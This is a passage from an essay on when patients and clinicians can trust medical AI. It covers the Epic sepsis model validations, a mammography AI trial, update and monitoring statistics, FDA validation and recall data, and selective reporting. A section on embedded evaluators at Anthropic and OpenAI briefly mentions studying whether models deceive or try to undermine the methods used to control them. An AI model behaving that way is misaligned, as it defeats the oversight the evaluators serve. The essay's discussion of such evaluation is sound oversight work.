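Testers can sometimes correct for a covariate shift too. If a system is wrong about 2% of clear photographs and 12% of cloudy ones, its error rate is 3% at a clinic where a tenth of the photographs are cloudy and 7% where half of them are. This correction works only if the original test included enough cloudy photographs. After a concept shift, the old answers no longer fit the data, so somebody has to test the system again.

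### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and in 2018 Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, and most of those patients received antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

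The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Both figures can therefore be correct, and Singh did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Epic measured how well the model predicts that doctors will recognise sepsis, but a hospital buys an early warning system to detect sepsis that its doctors have not yet recognised.

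The model's inputs made the problem worse. They included antibiotics, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. The model relied on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients with sepsis received treatments or medical tests.

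This first version was a form of logistic regression, which people can read if they have the weights. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might well have guessed what was wrong, which is a reason to make at least the inputs public. But using a readable type of model did not prevent the fault, and hundreds of hospitals used the model anyway. The second version, from 2022, combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. Wong and colleagues found that it did better than the first at every hospital system they studied.

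How well the first version worked depended heavily on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. Depending on which of these validations a hospital read, it could have expected anything from a useful tool to one slightly worse than guessing.

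Epic changed more than the type of model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trained the second version on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each site trains the model on local data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

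| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up. A score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at MetroHealth, so copying thresholds from another hospital is risky. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. They also had to exclude many patients with sepsis, 30% of them in Michigan, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the AUC doesn't show how well the model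 works for those patients.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan results. Wong and colleagues did not design the four-system study to measure whether either version saves lives.

### Systems in people's hands

Even with the same patients, a system may do worse in use than in testing because people have to supply its input and act on its output. A test of the system alone leaves out both steps.

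In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they considered and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others could use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

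Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and recommended the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who had no model, chose a course of action about as well and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

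The models' advantage disappeared in their conversations with users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly any better than chance at picking out the right ones. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

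Two cheaper kinds of test would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues found almost no correlation between the results and the models' scores on examination questions about the same topics. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied less and correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

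The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Newer models are far more capable than these three. But the old models could already identify the relevant conditions almost every time, so more medical knowledge could have narrowed the gap only slightly. Newer models would have to produce better questions and clearer answers, and only a test with users can show whether they do. IDx-DR's investigators partly addressed this problem by having novices take the photographs, and the patient only has to understand one of two results.

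A model with high test scores can also fall short on work it does alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The article gives reasons why a model can do better on benchmarks than at real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Real tasks require a model to find the context and use several tools. A hospital has the same reasons to test a system on its own work instead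 of relying on benchmark scores, although Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, have little to do with medicine.

### A trial in actual screening

The best evidence of how an AI system performs in actual use comes from measuring it there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

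The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Counting them reveals many of the cancers that screening missed, without re-examining every healthy woman, but it takes about two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

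The investigators decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. They found 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000 women. The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4. Some of the additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms after more than two years, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Even so, the AI detected more cancers among real patients without raising more false alarms. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives similar figures for 463,094 women in Germany, where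 screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore justifies women's trust in this combination of radiologists and AI, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that reads mammograms alone.

### Updates

In a long trial, the software may change before the results appear. The Swedish investigators used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. Clinics could already use version 2.1 in December 2024, more than a year before the results on interval cancers were published.

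In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Because the investigators knew which women had later had a diagnosis, they could count how many cancers got a 10:

| | Both versions | Only 1.7 | Only 2.1 | Neither |
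|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 631 | 11 | 58 | 37 |
| 200 interval cancers | 66 | 24 | 23 | 87 |

For cancers found at screening, the update was a clear improvement, raising the total from 642 to 689. For interval cancers, the total barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 47 of the 200 women would have had a different result. The new version also gave a 10 to 31% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25%. A woman who hears that the new version is better on average doesn't know whether it is better for a cancer like hers.

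Comparing versions is still a cheap way to save part of an old record. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

If the old version was wrong about 2% of cases and the new version disagrees with it about 1%, the new version is wrong about at most 3%. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers. Experts only have to examine the cases on which the versions differ to learn whether the update helped. The 3% limit applies only to the kinds of cases on which both versions ran, so a new camera would still require a new test.

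In the United States, manufacturers normally have to apply to the FDA again before they make a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval in advance for the changes it describes, as part of the FDA's review of the device. They can still apply for each change separately. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the first guidance to December 2024 and the current, final version to 18 August 2025.

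In a plan for a retinal system, for example, the manufacturer might promise to retrain the system on photographs from a new camera, test it on 1,000 patients, and release it only if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points lower than before. A regulator would have to ask which earlier version the manufacturer will use for comparison. If the manufacturer compares each version with the previous one, five updates could together lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule, so comparing every version with the original is safer. The test patients should also change from time to time, because a developer who tries many versions on the same 1,000 people will tend to choose one that happens to work well on them.

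With such a plan, a patient learns less from authorisation about the particular program in the clinic and more about the manufacturer's procedure for changing it. Authorisation can be a good reason for trust if that procedure includes a proper test of each change.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before an update cannot reveal a scratched lens or a change in the patients. Hospitals can look for such problems by monitoring inputs, such as the brightness of photographs and the age of patients, or outputs, such as how many patients the system refers and how often it is uncertain. They can follow both from day to day without knowing any correct diagnoses. They can also monitor outcomes, which are the only way to measure how often the system is wrong.

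It is hard to check how accurate an autonomous diagnostic system is in actual use. Specialists see the patients with positive results and discover the false alarms, but patients with negative results go home, and a missed case may go unnoticed for a year or more. To find missed cases sooner, the clinic has to send a random sample of patients with negative results to a specialist too.

How long it takes to notice a fault depends on what the clinic monitors. Suppose a clinic uses a system with IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity on ten patients a day, or 2,500 a year, of whom 5% have the disease. The clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing a drop of ten percentage points, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A standard approximation gives these figures:

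| Fault | What the clinic monitors | Patients needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls by ten points | Share of positive results | About 90 | Nine working days |
| Sensitivity falls by ten points | Share of positive results | About 28,000 | 11 years |
| Sensitivity falls by ten points | Specialist examinations of a random 10% of patients | About 1,600 examined | Over six years |

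A rise in false alarms is easy to notice because most patients are healthy, so the share of positive results jumps from 13% to 23%. When the system misses more disease, that share falls by only half a percentage point. Examining a random sample of patients is a much more efficient way to detect missed disease, but a sample of 1,600 includes only about 80 who are ill. By the time the clinic has examined 1,600 patients, it has given results to 16,000 people and missed about 80 more cases than it would have without the fault.

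If 100 clinics pooled their samples, they could detect a shared fault in a little over three weeks. Larger faults take less time to detect. A faulty camera at one clinic would lower the pooled sensitivity by only a tenth of a percentage point, so clinics also need to check their equipment directly.

Clinics also have to decide how often to look. If they run a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Engineers who supervise production lines often keep a running total instead, called a CUSUM, from "cumulative sum". For each patient whom the specialist finds to be ill, the clinic updates the total *S*:

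*S* ← max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*),

where *x* is 1 if the system missed the disease and 0 if it did not. The constant *k* lies between the normal miss rate, here 12.8%, and the rate that the clinic wants to detect, here 22.8%. As long as the system works normally, the subtraction of *k* keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After a fault, the total tends to rise, and the clinic investigates when it passes a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms and slower detection.

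Monitoring becomes harder when a system changes the outcomes it predicts. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so an alert can look correct partly because it prompted them. An alert that leads to treatment early enough to prevent sepsis will look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the second version, which suggests that the first effect was small. They add that there is no standard solution. Running a model without showing doctors its alerts would avoid both effects, but the hospitals in the study were relying on the alerts to care for patients.

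Somebody must also have the authority to act on the findings. Kelly proposes that developers and hospitals agree in advance on what counts as a breach, such as a statistically significant rise in calibration error above the level measured in validation. A breach would oblige the hospital to fix the problem or suspend the system. Many measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to set its own. A hospital with few patients might choose a threshold but rarely have enough data to show that the system had crossed it.

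### Can people trust a system that somebody monitors?

A patient has more reason to trust a system that an institution keeps checking. This doesn't contradict the idea that trust means relying on a system with little or no checking, because the patient and the institution check different things.

For Ferrario and Loi, trust excludes only monitoring by the person who relies on the output. A patient who accepts a negative result and goes home without a second examination trusts the system in this sense, even if the clinic sends every tenth patient to a specialist. The clinic's sample provides evidence about the system as a whole, but most patients' results go unchecked. If a physician approved every result before the patient received it, as in the first stage of the Utah pilot, the patient would be relying on the physician as well as the system.

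The clinic trusts the system only to a degree. It checks one result in ten, and those checks are part of its reason for accepting the other nine. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a similar but permanent arrangement. A clinical AI would at first only raise concerns, then make recommendations that people review, and finally take limited actions by itself. It would need evidence to move to each new stage, and supervision would continue even at the last.

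Monitoring also repairs a weakness in trust that rests on authorisation. Such trust is warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense because a system that failed its trial would not have reached the clinic. But if the camera deteriorates three years later, neither the trial result nor the patient's trust changes. With good monitoring, the clinic would notice and stop using the system, so patients' trust would still depend on how well the system works. However, monitoring does not protect patients who arrive before the fault is discovered. If a clinic needs six years to notice a ten-point drop in sensitivity, its monitoring gives patients little additional reason for trust.

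None of this requires an explanation of any output. The clinic can compare results with later diagnoses even if nobody understands the program. An explanation of a single output gives its recipient a way to check that output before relying on it, as the dermatologist did with the skin lesion. A patient who insists on such a check every time does not trust the system in the sense used here, though the caution may be sensible. Explanations also cannot replace data on outcomes. Even if Epic's software had shown every doctor that an order for antibiotics had raised a patient's score, the hospital would still have had to count diagnoses to find out that two thirds of the patients with sepsis never triggered an alert.

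## How can patients rely on tests they cannot check?

A hospital can count diagnoses to find out how often a system is wrong, but a patient with a negative result from IDx-DR can't, and has probably never read the trial. Everything the patient knows about the system's accuracy comes from what other people have said or written, which philosophers call testimony.

The Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid disagreed about when testimony justifies a belief. Hume thought people need evidence from experience that similar witnesses are usually right. Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. The disagreement makes little difference for medical AI, because the first person to vouch for a system usually works for the company that sells it, and even a follower of Reid could count that as a reason for doubt.

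John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople can be justified in believing something even when only experts have the evidence, as long as they have good reason to think the experts do have it. Otherwise, hardly anyone could justifiably believe anything about medicine. On this view, patients don't need to see the test data, but they do need good reason to think that someone competent has seen it.

### From the developer to the patient

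The developer has to test the software it will sell and report every test, including the failures. The researchers who publish the study have to explain which patients they left out and how they decided who was ill. A journal's reviewers seldom run the software or see the photographs, so they can object to a poor design but would probably miss invented data. The regulator has to make sure the evidence covers the use the developer will advertise. The clinic has to keep to that use, with the right camera and patients, and tell patients what a negative result does not rule out.

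A long chain can still be reliable, because people further along can catch earlier mistakes. Suppose ten of every 100 developers overstate their system's accuracy. A regulator who reanalyses the data and stops eight of those ten leaves two false claims among 92, or about 2%. A regulator who only reads the developers' summaries and stops none leaves all ten. Clinics and doctors may also add no check of their own, as when a clinic buys a system because the FDA authorised it and a doctor recommends it because the clinic bought it. The patient then hears several parties agree, though all of them are relying on one trial.

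Hospitals adopt some AI systems, such as the first Epic sepsis model, without FDA review. In that case, they relied largely on the developer's figures until outside researchers published their own.

### Certification

Schmidt and Blatt argue that most people have to judge a system mainly by its certification. Responsible users need reasons to think a system is reliable, but most lack the technical knowledge to find those reasons themselves. They could ask an expert, but experts vary in quality and laypeople are bad at telling which ones are good. Society therefore needs institutions that assess systems consistently, by recognised standards, while other experts watch them. Durán and Formanek count expert knowledge as a source of reliability, but Schmidt and Blatt object that they treat it as something individuals have and overlook institutions.

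Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies will usually be justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech lets critics expose misconduct. They also want certifiers to assess a system's users and their training, not just the software. For the rescue robot, certifiers would check that police officers know which kinds of radiation its map leaves out.

The argument gives good reason to think that patients need certifiers, but not that any particular certificate is reliable. Critics can expose a bad assessment only if they can see what the certifier relied on. In *If You’re Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi describe a program for reading chest X-rays whose developers reported that it did better than the average radiologist. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner examined the data and concluded that many of the labels were wrong and did not reflect clinical practice.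 Oakden-Rayner could do this because the images were public, which is rarely true of the data behind a commercial product.

Winter and Carusi interviewed researchers who were developing three AI systems to detect pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. They found that trust grew as clinicians and programmers worked out together what to compare the systems with. Clinicians who had helped choose the criteria could question the validation results, but others might be unable to, which could lead to "blind trust". Taking part is an advantage for those few clinicians, although people who have spent years on a project may judge it too kindly. Nobody can help develop every system they use, so clinicians who were not involved need the criteria in writing.

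### Promises that a hospital can check

Kelly proposes that every clinical AI system come with three explicit promises. The reliability promise is that the system is calibrated. The scope and equity promise covers whom the system is for and whether it works equally well for different groups. The shift and uncertainty promise is that the system will become less confident on unfamiliar data and pass such cases to a person.

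The developer supplies the evidence for each promise, and the hospital's governance body and clinical safety officer verify it. They repeat the check every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. If a system starts doing worse for one group, the hospital can suspend it, exclude that group from its stated scope, or have the developer recalibrate it.

Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, a prototype that sorts referrals to a Danish online psychiatric service, using data from 1,068 patients. Its calibration error was 4.1%. The prototype could refer a case to a clinician when its uncertainty was higher than in 95% of the validation cases. About one case in 20 would then go to a clinician as long as the mix of patients stayed the same, and a rising share would be a sign that it had changed. However, Kelly measures uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, which depends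 on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A clinic doesn't know that answer when a new patient arrives, so it would have to use another of Kelly's measures, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

The promises would make the clinic's link in the chain much stronger, because a hospital that verifies them does more than repeat the manufacturer's claims. But Kelly's contract is a professional understanding, not a legal one. It doesn't settle who pays when a system doesn't perform as promised, and the patient is not a party to it. A hospital without statisticians may also just read and file the developer's evidence without verifying it.

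### Missing validation and early recalls

In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found none for 226 of them, or 43%. By July 2025 the FDA's list had grown to more than 1,200 devices, according to TechTarget.

Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for another 218. Only 41 of the 505 had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. The summaries gave separate results for men and women for 145, and results by age for 117. A doctor who wants to know how well a device works for women over 70 will therefore usually not find out from its public summary. Devices without these published results aren't necessarily bad, because a manufacturer may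 have done good tests without publishing them.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall database. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for devices in general cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

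*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43, and found a weaker link. At any given time, devices without information on clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no link and with a stronger one than Lee and colleagues found. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so the second is not an independent test of the first. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures.

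Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. The FDA's definition includes corrections as well as removals, so a recall may mean only a software repair. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault, so a device that misses disease in patients who then go home may never appear in the database. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their products may also have more users, who find more faults. The better reason to insist on validation is that without it nobody can tell a patient how often the device is wrong.

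### Selective reporting

Published validation can mislead too, if developers choose what to publish. Suppose a useless system has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If it takes 20 independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who publishes only a test it passed can mislead readers even if the report describes that test accurately.

The effect on the published record is large. Suppose that ten of 100 systems are good, the other 90 are useless, and a good system passes a test 80% of the time.

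| | Good systems with a published pass | Useless systems with a published pass | Share of published passes that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test each, all published | 8 | 4 or 5 | 36% |
| Up to 20 tests each, only a pass published | 10 | 58 | 85% |

Developers rarely run 20 clinical trials, but they can easily try 20 versions of a system on one collection of images, or look for a good result in 20 groups of patients. Such attempts overlap, so the chance that at least one passes by luck is lower than the 64% for 20 independent tests, though usually still well above 5%.

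Choosing the best result also inflates the figures of systems that do work. If a system has a true sensitivity of 80% and its developer tests it on 20 separate groups of 100 ill patients, the best of the 20 results will average about 87%, the sensitivity IDx-DR achieved in its trial. The IDx-DR figure is more credible because the investigators set their targets in advance and an outside contractor held the results.

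Registering each trial publicly before it starts solves much of the problem, because readers can then see that 19 other trials took place. Testers who plan several comparisons can also set a stricter standard for each. If a useless system has only a 0.25% chance of passing each of 20 tests, its chance of passing at least one is back to about 5%. Neither remedy works for tests that a developer runs in private and never mentions.

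### Leakage and hidden test sets

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into a system's training, often by accident. A hospital may have several photographs of the same patient's eye, and if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the system can recognise the eye instead of the disease. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include examination questions with their answers. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers across 17 scientific fields in which other researchers had found leakage.

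If 30% of a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model has memorised them but answers only 70% of new questions correctly, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. Nobody can correct the score without knowing which questions leaked, and outsiders can only guess if the company doesn't publish its training data.

Test sets that the developer never sees can help prevent selective reporting. An independent assessor keeps the cases, runs the software on them and reports only the score. The assessor still has to limit the number of attempts, because otherwise a developer could submit 20 versions and report only the best one. If a language model runs only on its company's computers, the assessor has to send the questions there, so the company must agree not to keep them. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes like those in the labels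 that Oakden-Rayner criticised.

A prospective trial avoids most of this. The contractor locked IDx-DR's software before the trial's photographs were taken, so the software could not have been trained on them.

### What the law requires

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues point out that this does not require prospective testing on people. A patient who takes "FDA-cleared" to mean that investigators have tried the device on patients may be mistaken. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the FDA assessed it as a new type of device and set testing requirements for later ones. Manufacturers of similar retinal systems already have to meet these requirements, even if they use 510(k).

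Public disclosure is more limited. In the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can either provide a summary for publication or promise to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers of certified record-keeping software to show users how they had validated the predictive tools supplied with it. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

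The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a clinical evaluation of every device. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. But manufacturers must publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most diagnostic software.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most AI that needs a notified body's approval as a medical device. Kelly lists the main duties, which require developers to use data that represent the intended patients, test the system's accuracy and declare the results, document the tests, and monitor the system after sale. As passed in 2024, the act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August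 2028 at the latest. Either way, a patient who receives a result in December 2026 can't count on them yet. Even when they apply, the declared accuracy will go to the clinic in the instructions for use, and the test documents will go to the authorities, so patients will still depend on others to read both.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Medical products built on large language models depend partly on companies whose safety evidence is mostly confidential. In autumn 2026, two of these companies began to let outside evaluators see some of it. The evaluators study risks such as deception and loss of control, not diagnostic accuracy, but like medical certifiers, they have to vouch for evidence that the public can't see.

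Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information. The categories of sensitive information are defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

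The first results came three weeks later. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which most readers of a 510(k) summary do not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

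Publishing a disagreement is some evidence of independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the arrangement began that METR could not be one. METR is small, it acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Publishing an unwelcome opinion addresses part of this criticism, but it doesn't show what METR's staff would do if they might lose access for publishing one.

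OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

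OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much to allow a finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say this because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Otherwise, the public might have mistaken an inconclusive assessment for a reassuring one.

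### Reasonable and blind deference

A patient defers blindly if the people they rely on would have vouched for the system however bad it was. This applies Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust to institutions. Trust in IDx-DR passes this test fairly well, since a poor trial result would probably have kept the system out of clinics. A patient who has never heard of the trial can still reasonably defer to a doctor or clinic that knows about it.

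A device can be cleared for sale because it resembles an older one, with no clinical study in its public summary. A less accurate version might have received the same clearance, and a clinic that buys the device because it was cleared adds no check of its own. A patient who trusts the device because it is "FDA-cleared" is therefore deferring blindly, even if it is excellent. Using it may still be sensible when the alternative is no examination at all, but the lack of a better option does not justify trusting it.

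Patients don't have to check the tests themselves, but someone with no stake in the sale must have seen all the results, including the bad ones, and have been free to object. A patient can ask the clinic which study tested the system on people like them, and who besides the manufacturer saw the full data. If the clinic cannot find out, the patient has good reason to want a second examination.

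## What can explanations add when the testing is sound?

An explanation of a single result can change what people do with that result, even though it doesn't make the system more accurate. A clinician may use the explanation to catch an error, and a patient may use it to choose between treatments or to contest a decision. These uses could be valuable even if nobody doubts the testing.

### The clinician and the AI as a pair

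Most medical AI advises a clinician, who makes the final decision. Ferrario and Loi therefore distinguish trust in an AI from trust in the "AI-user dyad", the system together with its user. A patient relies on the pair, and the pair's accuracy depends partly on how well the doctor judges when to overrule the AI.

Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who overruled a program because it had relied on pixels far from the lesion. Before seeing the explanation, the dermatologist faced a dilemma. The program was more accurate on average than dermatologists with the same experience, so disagreeing with it was a poor reason to ignore it. The explanation gave the dermatologist a reason to overrule the program on this particular image. Consulting the explanation was a form of monitoring rather than a sign of trust, and it didn't change the program's error rate. But if dermatologists often catch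 errors this way, their patients will get fewer wrong diagnoses. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust medical AI in this sense only if it can trust at least some clinicians not to trust the AI completely.

A short calculation shows what the clinician has to achieve. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability *a*. The clinician wrongly overrules a share *s* of its right answers and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

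*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is higher than *a* only if

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, a clinician must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19, so a more accurate AI is harder to improve on. An explanation can help the pair by raising *r*, the rate at which the clinician overrules wrong answers, or by lowering *s*, the rate at which the clinician overrules right ones. Only a rise in *r* means the clinician is catching more of the AI's errors.

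Patients rarely know how reliable a particular pair of physician and AI system is. Ferrario and Loi point out that data on pairs are harder to collect than data on software, and that hospitals are unlikely to publish figures that could stigmatise a physician. They therefore regard explainability as a useful stand-in for those figures. Researchers can measure the average reliability of pairs, though, as they did in the Swedish mammography trial. They can also test whether explainability is a good stand-in by running experiments on whether explanations help clinicians notice errors.

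### Clinicians with a biased AI

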